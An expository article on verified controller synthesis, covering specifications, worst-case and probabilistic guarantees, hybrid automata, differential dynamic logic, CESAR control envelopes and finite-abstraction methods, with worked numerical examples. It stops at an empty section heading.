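# Verified Controller Synthesis for Systems with Unlike Components

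## Controllers, specifications and what a guarantee says

Verified controller synthesis automatically constructs a control policy together with a mathematical proof that the controlled system meets a stated requirement. The requirement may be that two aircraft never come too close, that the temperature in a reactor stays between two limits, or that a vehicle reaches a parking bay without hitting anything. The methods come from control engineering and computer science, and are intended for aircraft, road vehicles, robots, power grids, chemical plants and medical devices, where a wrong control policy can kill people. Most of these systems combine unlike parts. For example, a tank that warms over hours may have a valve that closes in milliseconds, a physical process may run under a program that switches modes, and a component with textbook equations may be connected to a neural network. Most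 of the difficulty lies in covering all of these parts with a single proof.

### The plant and its controller

The plant is the system that someone wants to control, physical or simulated. Its state x is a list of numbers that sums up everything in the plant's past that still matters for its future: for a car, roughly position, heading and speed. The input u is what the controller chooses, such as a steering angle. The disturbance d is whatever else acts on the plant without anyone choosing it: gusts, changes of load and often also the error in the equations themselves. With a clock that ticks at fixed intervals, the model of the plant is a single function,

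x⁺ = f(x, u, d),

where x⁺ is the state one tick later. Salamati (2024), in *Formal Controller Synthesis for Dynamical Systems*, gets this form from a differential equation by choosing a sampling period and holding input and disturbance constant over it. The convenience has a price, since a proof about the ticks leaves the moments between them uncovered unless someone adds a bound for those too. The model also includes limits on u and a set D of possible disturbances, and these matter as much as f does.

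A controller, or policy, is a rule that maps what is known of the state to an input. In the simplest case, the whole state is known and u = C(x). Substituting this rule into the model gives the closed loop, x⁺ = f(x, C(x), d), in which the plant and controller affect each other at every tick. The resulting sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), … is a trajectory. Open-loop control instead uses a schedule of inputs fixed in advance and applied regardless of the state.

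A small plant with two unlike components makes this concrete. Its numbers are invented, for easy arithmetic:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁ + 0.05x₂ + d₁

x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.05x₁ + u₂ + d₂

The first component is a slow passive store, such as a large tank, and x₁ is the deviation of its temperature from normal. It has no input of its own, and without outside influence its deviation shrinks by a tenth per tick. The second is a fast unstable unit whose deviation x₂ grows by a fifth per tick. Each component also adds a twentieth of its deviation to the other's per tick. The second component's input satisfies |u₂| ≤ 0.3, the disturbances satisfy |d₁|, |d₂| ≤ 0.05, and the safe set is |x₁| ≤ 1, |x₂| ≤ 1.

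Without control (u₂ = 0), the fast unit can leave the safe set. If x₂ starts at 0.5, with the store at zero and no disturbance, it goes through 0.60, 0.72 and 0.87 to 1.05, which is outside the safe set, at the fourth tick. Starting from zero with both disturbances held at 0.05, x₂ reaches 0.93 at the eighth tick and 1.18 at the ninth. A fixed schedule of inputs cannot guarantee safety either, so the controller must react to the state. If two runs follow the same schedule but their disturbances d₂ differ by 0.1 at the first tick only, the gap between their x₂ values grows by a factor of at least 1.2 per tick. Within 17 more ticks the gap exceeds 2, the width of the safe set, so at least one of the runs has left it.

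### Specifications

A specification states precisely which trajectories are acceptable. Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry (2000), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems*, use the standard division into safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires the state to stay in a given set, while a liveness property requires it to eventually enter a target set or to visit one infinitely often. In their air-traffic example, each aircraft flies inside an imaginary cylinder with a radius of 2.5 nautical miles and a height of 1,000 feet, and safety means that no two cylinders overlap. A reach-while-avoid specification combines the two kinds of property by requiring the state to reach a target without touching any obstacle before it arrives.

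Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such sentences as formulas that a program can process. Each basic statement corresponds to a region of the state space and is true at a tick when the state lies in that region. Formulas combine these statements using "and", "or", "not" (¬) and the time operators □ ("always from now on"), ◇ ("at some time from now on"), U ("until") and ○ ("at the next tick").

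| Specification | Formula |
|---|---|
| Safety | □ safe |
| Reach-while-avoid | (¬obstacle) U target |
| Liveness, once | ◇ target |
| Liveness, again and again | □◇ target |
| Settling near an equilibrium | ◇□ near |

The last row restates stability, the old concern of control theory, in a new notation. Asarin, Bournez and colleagues give this translation in *Effective Synthesis of Switching Controllers for Linear Systems* and call it rough.

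The reach-while-avoid formula above imposes nothing after the vehicle arrives, so a car that reaches the parking bay and then rolls into the wall behind it satisfies the specification. A safety specification has the opposite weakness, because a car that never moves usually satisfies it. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, describe how this came up early in their own field, where a controller can often meet the specification trivially by forbidding everything it is able to forbid. Researchers in that field therefore look for the most permissive controller, the one that rules out as little behaviour as the specification allows. Other branches of the subject add a liveness requirement or an objective function to minimise. Even with these additions, the proof concerns only the formula, and somebody still has to judge whether the formula captures what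 people want.

### Verification, synthesis and testing

Verification determines whether an existing controller, connected to a plant in a closed loop, meets a specification. Synthesis starts with only the plant and the specification and has to produce both the controller and the proof that the closed loop meets the specification. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), gives the usual name for the result, "correct-by-construction" control, since a formal guarantee accompanies each step of the design. Synthesis is harder than verification because it has to search among all possible controllers instead of checking one. If the search finds nothing, there may be no controller that meets the specification, or the search may have missed it.

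Testing means running the closed loop, on hardware or in simulation, a finite number of times. With no control, no disturbance and a start at exactly zero, the two-component plant stays at zero forever, so a year of testing this one case would reveal no failure. One run with disturbances of 0.05 reveals the failure in nine ticks. A single bad run refutes a safety claim, but finitely many good runs cannot establish it for all starting states and disturbances, because there are infinitely many of them. A finite run cannot refute a liveness claim unless the claim includes a deadline, since a vehicle that has not arrived after an hour may still arrive later.

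Proof does not replace testing. Samari and colleagues write that formal methods eliminate the need for costly validation after the design, but this is true only of the model, not of the plant. In the same survey, they explain that accurate models are often unavailable, and that those available are often too simple or too complex to use. Unlike a proof, a test on real hardware does not depend on f being right. Tomlin and colleagues are more careful when they describe an aircraft manoeuvre as proven safe "within the limits of the models used".

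### The guarantee and its quantifiers

Written out in full, a guarantee from synthesis has this form:

There is a controller C such that, for every initial state x(0) in X₀ and every sequence of disturbances d(0), d(1), d(2), … in D, the trajectory of x⁺ = f(x, C(x), d) satisfies the specification.

The guarantee begins with "there is a controller", so the same controller must work for everything quantified after it. The reversed statement, that for every sequence of disturbances some sequence of inputs would have worked, is much weaker and of little use, because it lets the inputs depend on future disturbances. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, describe control as a game against Nature. Nature picks the initial state, and then at each tick the controller sees the state and picks an input, and Nature sees that input and picks a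 disturbance, which makes 2N + 1 moves for N ticks. An opponent who always finds the worst disturbance is a way of expressing "for every", not an assumption that real disturbances are malicious.

X₀ must also be chosen with care, because a state can be safe now even if no controller can keep it safe. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time. Bertsekas (1972) showed in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* that some controller can keep the state in a region forever, from at least one starting point, exactly when the region contains a set that some controller can keep the state inside from every point in the set. Such a set is called an invariant set, because the closed loop never leaves it once inside. The region has a largest invariant set of this kind, and for a safety specification X₀ must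 lie inside it. Bertsekas also proved that if a control rule that changes with time can keep the state in the region, a fixed rule u = C(x) can too, which is why much of the field looks only for fixed rules.

For every finite number of ticks there may be a controller that succeeds for that long, yet none that succeeds for ever. Bertsekas constructed a plant with a single state variable in which this happens from certain states. It cannot happen when f is continuous, the disturbance is added to it, and the sets of states and inputs are closed and bounded. These conditions are fairly mild, and most engineering models satisfy them. Even then, a proof for a hundred ticks does not guarantee success beyond them.

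The guarantee is conditional on its assumptions. If the theorem assumes |d₂| ≤ 0.05, it no longer applies when the two-component plant experiences a disturbance of 0.06. The closed loop may well still meet its specification, but the proof does not show that it will.

### Worst case, probability and confidence

The worst-case guarantee above requires only the set D, not probabilities. This suits cases where engineers know the limits of a disturbance better than its distribution, or where they must respect a tolerance with certainty. Bertsekas and Rhodes call this approach "pessimistic" and contrast it with the usual practice of their day, which was to aim for good average performance. The drawback is that the controller has to withstand sequences of disturbances that may never occur in the life of the plant, and if the engineer makes D too large, no controller can meet the specification.

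When the distribution of the disturbances is available, the guarantee can instead be that, for every initial state in X₀, the trajectory satisfies the specification with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the disturbances acting on the plant, so if the closed loop is run many times, a fraction of at most about δ of the runs will fail. Such a bound means little without its time horizon. If the chance of leaving the safe set is one in ten thousand at each tick, independently of the past, the chance of failure is about 1 per cent over 100 ticks and 63 per cent over 10,000 ticks, which is less than 17 minutes at ten ticks a second.

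Statistical confidence is a different use of probability, though it is also expressed as a percentage. It arises when no reliable f is available and the proof rests on a finite number of samples from the plant. Samari and colleagues explicitly warn against confusing the two uses, because here the randomness comes from drawing the samples, and the plant itself may be deterministic. A typical statement is that, with confidence at least 1 − β, the conditions the proof needs fail on at most a fraction ε of the states, weighted by how likely the sampling is to pick them. Sampling bounds relate ε and β to the number of samples.

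With β = 0.000001, the chance of an unluckily misleading data set is one in a million. With ε = 0.01, the conditions of the proof may fail on a hundredth of the states, and nobody knows which ones. According to the survey, rare but critical violations therefore remain possible. The share of runs affected can be larger than a hundredth, because every run ends up in those states if the closed loop tends to settle there. So a claim such as "99.9 per cent safe" is close to meaningless until one knows whether the remaining 0.1 per cent refers to runs of the plant, regions of its state space or possible data sets. For a random plant with an unknown model, it can involve all three.

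### Soundness and completeness

A synthesis method is sound if, whenever it returns a controller and a proof, the closed loop meets the specification under the listed assumptions. It is complete if it finds a controller whenever one exists. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "no controller found" is sound. Good sound methods therefore differ from bad ones in how often they find a controller and how large a plant they can handle.

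No synthesis method can be both sound and complete for general nonlinear plants, because basic synthesis problems for them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. Like most of the field, Salamati uses sound but incomplete methods for the general case and complete ones for narrower classes. Even for linear systems, the thesis shows that deciding whether inputs from a box-shaped set can steer the system from one given point to another is at least as hard as the Positivity problem, which is in effect the problem of deciding whether a linear system without any input ever enters a given half of its space. Whether an algorithm exists for the Positivity problem has been an open question for decades.

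When a synthesis method is incomplete, its failure to find a controller is hard to interpret. Many methods replace the plant with a simplified model and search there. If the simplification is sound but not complete, a controller that works on the simplified model carries over to the plant, but the plant may still have a controller when the search fails. Similarly, a barrier certificate is a function that separates the reachable states from the unsafe ones, and failure to find one for a nonlinear plant doesn't show whether the plant is safe. Methods that divide the state space into cells usually respond to failure by trying again with smaller cells, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A negative answer therefore often means only that the method found no controller with the grid and memory it had.

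### Origins

The subject began separately in logic and in control engineering. The logician Alonzo Church posed the discrete problem of constructing a device whose responses satisfy a formula whatever inputs arrive. Büchi and Landweber solved it in 1969, and computer scientists now call the field reactive synthesis. For continuous states and bounded disturbances, Bertsekas and Rhodes had a geometric solution by 1971. Peter Ramadge and W. M. Wonham gave control engineers a discrete theory of their own. They modelled the plant as a finite-state machine that generates events, and added a supervisor that can disable some events, such as a machine starting, but not others, such as its breaking down. Wonham and colleagues recall a reception between indifference and hostility. One anonymous reviewer declared that finite automata "have no place in control engineering", and the main paper came out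 in 1987 after a third journal had accepted it. Attempts at industrial use soon met another obstacle, the number of joint states, which is already nearly ten million for ten machines with five states each. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) found the two communities still working largely apart and formally connected their problems. The problems differ partly in their rules. *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control* (2025) points out that supervisory control has no turns, and the environment may always act before the controller does. Work on hybrid systems, which mix continuous change with discrete switches, brought the discrete and continuous theories together. Asarin and colleagues wrote a program that computes when a controller should switch between linear modes to avoid a set of bad states,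 and Tomlin and colleagues extended the game against disturbances to hybrid systems with nonlinear dynamics.

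## Systems whose components follow different kinds of dynamics

The two components of the small plant above could differ more, since both follow linear equations with known coefficients and update on the same clock. Engineers call a system heterogeneous for at least six reasons, and each one invalidates a different step of a proof.

### Six senses of "heterogeneous"

In the mildest case, the components follow the same equations with different parameters, like trucks in a convoy with different loads and brakes. A numerical proof for a 20-tonne truck does not cover a 30-tonne one, so checking one truck is not enough to verify the rest. The usual remedy is to keep the mass as a symbol throughout the proof.

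Components may also have different equations and different numbers of state variables. In a power grid, a model of a rotating generator may need six variables and a model of a battery two. Many proofs about groups of identical components show that the difference between two components' states shrinks. That difference is undefined when the states have different numbers of variables, so a proof for unlike components has to use what the components exchange, such as power.

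A train under computer control mixes continuous and discrete change. A proof can show that a quantity never rises during continuous motion by checking that its rate of change is never positive. But when the computer switches from traction to brakes, the acceleration jumps and has no rate of change at that instant, so the check does not apply. Induction over program steps, the standard technique for software, can handle the switch but ignores the distance the train travels between steps.

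The worst-case argument can fail when a deterministic autopilot flies through random turbulence. If gust strength follows a normal distribution in the model, it has no limit, so no bounded set D contains all gusts. The proof must then bound a probability over a stated time horizon.

Fast and slow components make it hard to choose a sampling period. For the slow tank and fast valve mentioned earlier, a tick of one millisecond means 3.6 million ticks an hour, and small approximation errors at each tick can add up to a large one. With a tick of one minute, the model misses the valve's movement. One solution is to treat the fast part as an instantaneous switch, which is sound only if someone bounds what happens during the switch. Doyen, Frehse and colleagues note in *Verification of Hybrid Systems* that discrete dynamics in systems biology arise in this way, as an abstraction of fast continuous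 processes. Another solution is to split the controller into layers with different clocks.

A system can also combine known and learned parts. A drone may have textbook equations for the motion of its body and a neural network that predicts the air forces near the ground. Proofs on paper substitute the system's dynamics f into a formula and simplify, but a network with thousands of units makes the formula too large to simplify by hand. If the network was fitted to data, there is also no proof of how closely its output matches the real force.

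### Hybrid automata

The standard model of continuous change with discrete switches is the hybrid automaton. *The Theory of Hybrid Automata* (Henzinger, 1996) defines it as a labelled graph. Each node is a mode, such as "heater on", with a flow, usually a differential equation for the continuous variables, and a condition that must hold while the system is in that mode. Each edge is a switch between modes, with a guard that must be true for the switch to happen and a reset that gives the variables their new values. Henzinger calls the condition on a mode an "invariant condition", but it is a modelling assumption, whereas a set has to be proved invariant.

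A thermostat illustrates these parts. Let x be the temperature of a room in °C, with 10 °C outside and time in hours. The numbers are again invented.

| Mode | Flow | Stay while | Guard for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | x′ = −0.5(x − 10) | x ≥ 18 | x ≤ 19 |
| On | x′ = −0.5(x − 30) | x ≤ 22 | x ≥ 21 |

With the heater off, the room cools from 20 °C to 19 °C in 12.6 minutes and to 18 °C in 26.8 minutes. The guard allows the heater to switch on from 12.6 minutes onward, and the staying condition forces it to switch on by 26.8 minutes, so the automaton has a separate trajectory for every switching time in between. If the heater switches on at 19 °C, the room takes another 24.1 minutes to reach 21 °C. The temperature does not jump at a switch, so it needs no reset. If switches had to be at least five minutes apart, the designer would add a clock variable, put "clock ≥ 5 minutes" in the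 guards and reset the clock to zero at each switch.

If the room starts between 18 and 22 °C, it stays in that range. In the Off mode the temperature falls, so it cannot pass 22 °C, and at 18 °C the switch to On is both available and compulsory. The same argument applies to the On mode, with the direction and limits reversed. However, the model assumes that the thermostat reacts in time. A real thermostat that reads the temperature every 20 minutes can read 19.01 °C, leave the heater off, and read 17.6 °C the next time.

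### Zeno behaviour

If the designer closes the gap between the guards, so that the heater may go on at x ≤ 20 and off at x ≥ 20, the automaton can switch back and forth at exactly 20 °C without any time passing. Infinitely many switches in a finite time are called Zeno behaviour. A bouncing ball is the usual example. If its first flight lasts one second and each later flight lasts half as long as the one before, it completes infinitely many bounces within two seconds.

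An induction over the number of bounces covers every bounce but never reaches the two-second mark, so it proves nothing about what happens afterwards. In synthesis, a controller could also satisfy a safety formula by switching ever faster, so that the model's clock never reaches the moment of collision. No hardware can switch this way, so designers exclude such solutions by requiring time to advance without limit or by setting a minimum time between switches.

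Zeno behaviour also increases the computing power of simple systems. *Refining the Undecidability Frontier of Hybrid Automata* considers a class of systems with only two continuous variables, which change at piecewise constant rates. If the model admits Zeno executions, these systems can simulate a two-counter machine, which can compute anything an ordinary computer can. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it halts, so no algorithm can determine in general which states these systems reach.

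### Which synthesis problems are decidable

According to *Minkowski games* (2016), most synthesis problems for hybrid automata are undecidable. The known exceptions restrict the flows or the switches severely.

| Class of system | Restriction | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Timed automata | every variable is a clock running at rate 1 | decidable |
| Initialised singular automata | one constant rate per variable and mode; a switch that changes the rate also resets the variable | decidable for LTL |
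| Initialised rectangular automata | as above, but the rate may vary within a fixed interval | decidable if the model supplies the switching conditions, undecidable if synthesis must find them |
| Bounded rectangular automata in discrete time | rates within fixed intervals, bounded variables, control at fixed ticks | decidable |
| Linear hybrid automata in discrete time | linear constraints on variables and rates | undecidable |
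| O-minimal hybrid systems | rich flows, but every switch resets every variable | decidable if the underlying arithmetic is |

The entry for singular automata comes from *Deciding the synthesis problem for hybrid games through bisimulation* (2024), which proves that each game on such an automaton matches a game on a timed automaton move for move, so algorithms for timed games solve both. The last entry comes from *O-Minimal Hybrid Reachability Games* (2009). Resets in these games erase all memory of the continuous state, which few physical plants do. Decidability can depend as much on the rules about timing as on the equations. For one family of systems whose modes offer a polytope of possible rates, *Minkowski games* reports that safety control is decidable when the controller may choose arbitrarily short delays, but undecidable when moves have a fixed duration.

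Even the thermostat falls outside every class in the table, because its temperature follows an exponential curve and keeps its value when the mode switches. But its safety proof took only a few lines. A particular plant can have a short proof even when its class is undecidable, and much of the field relies on this.

### Differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a language for writing such proofs so that a computer can check each step. Platzer (2025), in *Hybrid dynamical systems logic and its refinements*, surveys the logic and its relatives. The models are hybrid programs, which combine:

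- assignments, such as a := −b for "brake";
- tests ?Q, which discard every run in which Q is false;
- differential equations x′ = f(x) & Q, which run for any length of time inside the region Q;
- sequence (α; β), free choice (α ∪ β) and repetition (α*).

The formula [α]P means that P holds after every run of the program α, and ⟨α⟩P means that P holds after at least one run. A typical safety claim is "assumptions → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe".

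The axioms reduce a claim about a program to claims about its parts. For instance, [α ∪ β]P holds exactly if [α]P and [β]P both hold. One of Platzer's examples is a car at position x with speed v that must not pass the point m. In the braking case, the axioms reduce the claim to one about the equations x′ = v, v′ = −b. Another axiom replaces these equations with their solution, which leaves the arithmetic statement that x + vt − bt²/2 ≤ m for all t ≥ 0. For a car moving forward, the left side is greatest at t = v/b, where it equals x + v²/2b. The car is therefore safe exactly if v² ≤ 2b(m − x). A general procedure called quantifier elimination finds such conditions automatically.

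Most differential equations have no closed-form solution. For these, a proof can use a differential invariant, a formula that stays true as the system follows the equation, and establish it from rates of change alone. While the car brakes, v² + 2bx changes at the rate 2v(−b) + 2bv = 0, so it keeps its initial value. If that value is at most 2bm, then x can never exceed m, because v² is never negative. Likewise, a proof can handle repetition with a loop invariant, a formula that holds at the start, still holds after any one round of controller and plant, and implies safety. In the terms of the previous section, a loop invariant describes an invariant set.

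For polynomial differential equations, the rules of dL can prove every true invariant written in real arithmetic and disprove every false one, but a person or another program still has to propose the invariant. For hybrid programs, the logic reduces each valid formula to facts about differential equations alone, and no algorithm can decide those facts in general.

The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks dL proofs with a trusted core of a few thousand lines, and the tool chain VeriPhy extends the guarantee to machine code. In work on ACAS X, the US Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system, researchers reduced half a trillion cases to one page of dL and found 15 billion counterexamples. Platzer also discusses the problem of a thermostat that reacts late. Event-triggered models assume that the controller reacts at the exact moment that matters, which makes them easy to verify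 but unrealistic. A time-triggered model only requires the controller to act at least every T seconds, which is easy to build but hard to verify. A related logic can prove that every run of the time-triggered system is also a run of the event-triggered one, so the event-triggered proof covers both.

One dL proof can cover components with different masses and braking forces by representing these parameters as symbols, and dL's programs can describe continuous and discrete change together. Random behaviour and systems with an unlimited number of vehicles each need a separate logic. Platzer describes large systems as a continuing challenge, even though proofs of their submodels can be combined.

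### Control envelopes and CESAR

In the car proof, a person still has to decide when the controller may accelerate. Control-envelope synthesis finds such conditions automatically. It computes an envelope, the set of all permitted actions for each state, rather than a single controller. Any controller that stays inside the envelope is safe, whether its designers tuned it for speed or for fuel. An envelope can therefore also supervise an untrusted controller at run time. The aim is similar to finding the most permissive controller in supervisory control, but for plants modeled by differential equations.

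*CESAR* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) presents a method called Control Envelope Synthesis via Angelic Refinements. An engineer first provides an incomplete model. In the main example, a train at position p with speed v must stop before point e. It can accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and its controller acts at least every T seconds. The engineer leaves blank the condition for each action and the set of states in which the train may start.

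CESAR turns this model into a game. The controller picks an action in each round, and the environment chooses how long the round lasts, up to T, and when the game ends. Because the controller does not set the length of the rounds, it cannot win by Zeno behaviour. The states from which the controller can always win form the largest invariant set, and the optimal envelope permits an action exactly when the state is guaranteed to stay in that set throughout the next round. This definition does not yet give a usable formula, because the game can have any number of rounds.

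The next step makes the game harder for the controller and easier to solve. Any state from which the controller still wins is also a winning state of the original game, so the step is sound. The simplest restriction allows only one action, repeated for ever. If repeating the action changes nothing, as with constant braking, the endless loop collapses into a single differential equation of unlimited duration. For the train, quantifier elimination then gives

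e − p > v²/2B,

which means that the remaining distance must exceed the braking distance. Braking is always permitted in this set. The train may accelerate only if the same inequality will still hold after a full period T, which works out as

e − p > vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B.

At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the train can stop if it has more than 200 metres left, but it may accelerate only if it has more than about 230.

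Some plants need a change of action before they reach safety, so CESAR also lets the fallback strategy switch up to n times before it settles on one action. For each switch, the controller chooses an action and a duration, and the choice must keep the plant safe even if the controller's next chance to act comes up to T late. In one benchmark, a robot that can only go left or down at speed V moves through a bent corridor of width 2R. If the robot can never switch actions, only the vertical arm is safe. With one switch, the horizontal arm is also safe, apart from a dead end, if VT < 2R. Otherwise the robot could overshoot the turn between two decisions. A second switch adds no safe states, which means that more switches cannot add any, so CESAR can stop.

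The result may still miss some safe states, such as those of a car that must circle a race track at constant speed and so never settles on one action. Kabra and colleagues therefore also compute states from which the environment is sure to win. If these states and the invariant set together cover all states, the envelope is optimal. To show that accelerating never helps the train, they compare two copies of the model, one of which may only brake.

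On a laptop, CESAR synthesised an envelope for each of eight benchmarks in 14 to 49 seconds, and KeYmaera X verified each one in 8 to 44 seconds. Six of the eight are optimal, although the team ran the optimality tests by hand. The other two, a parachute jump and Curvebot, have equations without usable solutions, so CESAR relies on differential invariants from another tool. The optimality results matter more than the number of correct envelopes, since an envelope that allows no starting states is always correct. The main bottleneck is quantifier elimination, whose running time can grow doubly exponentially. One benchmark exceeded a 20-minute limit until the team simplified the formulas at intermediate steps, which reduced the time to 26 seconds.

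### Envelopes from numerical tools

Numerical reachability tools compute all the states that a plant can reach within a given time. They handle more state variables than quantifier elimination does, but they round their numbers, and nobody has formally verified the tools in question. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) uses such a tool to compute the envelope and then checks the result in dL. The envelope is a zonotope, the set of points c + Gλ, where c is the centre, G is a matrix and every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1.

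They prove that two conditions on a single sampling period guarantee safety for all time. Some permitted input must again be available at the end of the period, and the state must stay in the safe set throughout it. The state may leave the invariant set between samples, which allows larger envelopes. To cover the motion within a period, the proof uses a Taylor model, which is a polynomial approximation with a proved error interval. The remaining step is to show that one zonotope lies inside another. A numerical solver proposes a small matrix and vector as a witness, with a margin for rounding, and KeYmaera X only has to check that the witness satisfies a few linear conditions.

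Both case studies have only two state variables. The first is a point mass with position and velocity, a force of at most 1 newton and a sampling period of 0.1 seconds. The second is a jet-engine model whose states are mass flow and pressure rise. Hellwig and colleagues checked the final containment visually in both, though their theorem would permit a formal proof. For the point mass, the error bounds in the Taylor model are also far too small to include the stated disturbances of up to 0.1, so this part of the proof can only apply to undisturbed motion. Hellwig and colleagues call their workflow scalable, but examples this small do not show that it scales to larger systems.

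### One proof for many temperature controllers

Braking gives the train a safe fallback. A heater has none, because leaving it on eventually overheats the target and leaving it off eventually lets the target get too cold. Isasa, Abou El Wafa and colleagues, in *Safe Temperature Regulation*, verified a controller for this problem with every physical constant left as a symbol. The heater has temperature T_h and the target T_c, and the surroundings stay at T_s:

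T_h′ = (P − G_h(T_h − T_c)) / C_h

T_c′ = (G_h(T_h − T_c) − G_c(T_c − T_s)) / C_c

P is the heating power, or zero when the heater is off. The constants C_h and C_c are heat capacities, and G_h and G_c measure how easily heat passes from heater to target and from target to surroundings. The target must stay between T_min and T_max. The controller may turn the heater on if T_h ≤ B_heat and off if T_h ≥ B_cool, where τ is the longest time between decisions and

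B_heat = (T_max(G_h + G_c) − G_cT_s)/G_h − Pτ/C_h

B_cool = (T_min(G_h + G_c) − G_cT_s)/G_h · C_h/(C_h − G_hτ).

Both bounds come from the heater temperature at which the target would stop warming or cooling, adjusted for what can happen within τ seconds. The loop invariant treats the two directions separately: a rising target will turn before T_max and a falling one before T_min. KeYmaera X verified the controller for unlimited time under these assumptions:

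- All the constants are positive, and at the start the surroundings are no warmer than the target and the target no warmer than the heater.
- The target starts between T_min and T_max, and the heater between B_cool and B_heat. This also requires B_cool ≤ B_heat, which ensures that the controller always has a permitted action.
- The controller acts at least every τ seconds, and C_h > G_hτ.
- The heater is strong enough: P > T_max(G_h + G_c) − G_cT_s − G_hT_min.

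An engineer with a different incubator or building can insert its constants and check these conditions without a new proof. The target's heat capacity C_c appears in neither bound, so safety in the model does not depend on what someone puts into the heated space.

The team tested the controller on an insulated box whose air had to stay between 36.5 and 37.75 °C. The controller kept the air within this range with two calibrated sets of constants, and with a third in which the team had nearly doubled C_c. The recorded runs last only about ten minutes. The heater has no sensor, so the controller relied on an estimate of T_h from a Kalman filter, which the proof does not cover. In the fourth test, the team raised G_c to one and a half times its calibrated value, and the temperature left the range. Isasa and colleagues attribute this largely to the filter, which used the same wrong constant and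 therefore estimated the heater's temperature incorrectly.

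## Synthesis on a finite model of the system

Proofs in dL depend on a formula for the invariant set, and for many plants nobody can find one. Another family of methods needs no such formula. A program divides the state space into finitely many cells, builds a finite model, usually called a finite abstraction or symbolic model, and determines from which cells a controller can succeed. As Salamati describes the procedure, the program also divides time and inputs into small pieces, computes where each cell can lead, solves a game on the resulting graph and uses the solution to control the plant.

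### Building the model

The fast unstable unit of the small plant above is simple enough to work by hand. It follows x₂⁺ = 1.2x₂ + 0.05x₁ + u₂ + d₂, with |u₂| ≤ 0.3 and |d₂| ≤ 0.05, and must satisfy |x₂| ≤ 1. Assume for now that |x₁| ≤ 1. The slow store and the disturbance then together shift x₂ by at most 0.1 per tick. Twenty cells of width 0.1 cover the safe range, and one more abstract state represents everything outside it. The inputs run from −0.3 to 0.3 in steps of 0.1.

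For each cell and input, the program needs an interval that contains every possible next state. The cell [0.9, 1.0] grows to [1.08, 1.2], the input −0.3 moves it to [0.78, 0.9], and the margin of 0.1 on both sides gives [0.68, 1.0]. This interval is safe and overlaps four cells, so the finite model gets four transitions. When a cell has several successors for the same input, the controller cannot choose which one occurs. The input −0.2 gives [0.78, 1.1], which includes unsafe states.

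The exact set of next states of a nonlinear plant usually can't be computed, but a box that contains it is enough. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, compute such boxes from a growth bound, which limits how far apart two trajectories with the same input can move in one sampling period. The program simulates the centre of the cell and places a box around the result. In the example, the centre moves from 0.95 to 0.84, the half-width grows from 0.05 to 0.06, and adding the margin of 0.1 to the half-width gives [0.68, 1.0] again.

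The finite model uses only these boxes to represent the plant, so the method suits systems with unlike components. A box can come from a linear equation, a differential equation without a closed-form solution or a neural network. A discrete mode only adds another copy of the grid, so a thermostat with two modes needs two copies.

### Solving the game

For a safety specification, the program starts with all safe cells and repeatedly discards the hopeless ones:

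W₀ = all safe cells

Wₖ₊₁ = the cells in Wₖ that have an input whose successors all lie in Wₖ

The algorithm stops when a round removes no cells, which must happen because the number of cells is finite. The remaining cells form the largest invariant set of the finite model, and the controller is a table that lists the permitted inputs for each one. In the example, the first round removes no cells, so the table has 20 rows.

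With a weaker actuator, |u₂| ≤ 0.2, the cell [0.9, 1.0] has no safe input, so the first round removes it and its mirror image, [−1.0, −0.9]. The best input for [0.8, 0.9] leads into [0.66, 0.98], which overlaps a removed cell, so the second round removes [0.8, 0.9] too. The removals continue inwards but stop before [0.4, 0.5], which is kept because the input −0.2 takes it into [0.18, 0.5]. Ten cells remain, covering −0.5 to 0.5. This is also the exact answer for the plant, because above 0.5 the worst case pushes x₂ up by 0.2x₂ + 0.1 per tick, more than the actuator can offset.

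For a reachability specification, the set grows instead. The program starts with the target cells and, in each round, adds every cell that has an input whose successors are all already in the set. If the program adds a cell in round k, the plant reaches the target from that cell within k ticks. To avoid obstacles, the program never adds obstacle cells. Specifications such as □◇ target need a growing loop nested inside a shrinking one.

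### Carrying the controller back to the plant

At run time, a quantizer finds the cell that contains the measured state, and the controller looks up an input in the table. Reissig and colleagues give the condition under which this works. Let Q relate plant states to abstract states. As in *Quantitative Implementation Strategies for Safety Controllers* (2017), "x is related to q" can simply mean that x lies in the cell q. Q is a feedback refinement relation if, for every related pair x and q:

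- every input that the finite model allows at q is also possible at x;
- for each such input, every abstract state related to a possible next state of x is a successor of q.

Induction over the ticks shows that every trajectory of the real closed loop has a matching trajectory in the finite one. The plant therefore satisfies the specification if every trajectory of the finite loop does, provided that a cell is labelled "safe" or "target" only when every state in it is. Reissig and colleagues also prove the converse, that if trajectories match in this way for every controller, Q must be a feedback refinement relation.

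An alternating simulation relation is an older and weaker condition. For each input of the finite model, the plant needs only some input, possibly a different one, such that every possible next plant state is related to at least one of the model's successor states. *Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) describes feedback refinement as a special case of this condition. Under the weaker condition, the right plant input may depend on the exact state. In one of Reissig's examples, two plant states share an abstract state, but the input that makes progress in one does not in the other, so a controller that receives only the abstract state cannot determine which input to use. The refined controller may also have to contain the whole abstraction, with perhaps millions of states and billions of transitions, while feedback refinement requires only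 the quantizer and the controller for the finite model.

Feedback refinement can also cover sensor errors, because Q may relate one plant state to several cells. If the sensor is off by up to 0.02, a reading in [0.8, 0.9] can come from a true value of 0.92, from which the input −0.2 may lead to 1.004. The controller therefore has to use −0.3 for this cell.

### What a failed search means

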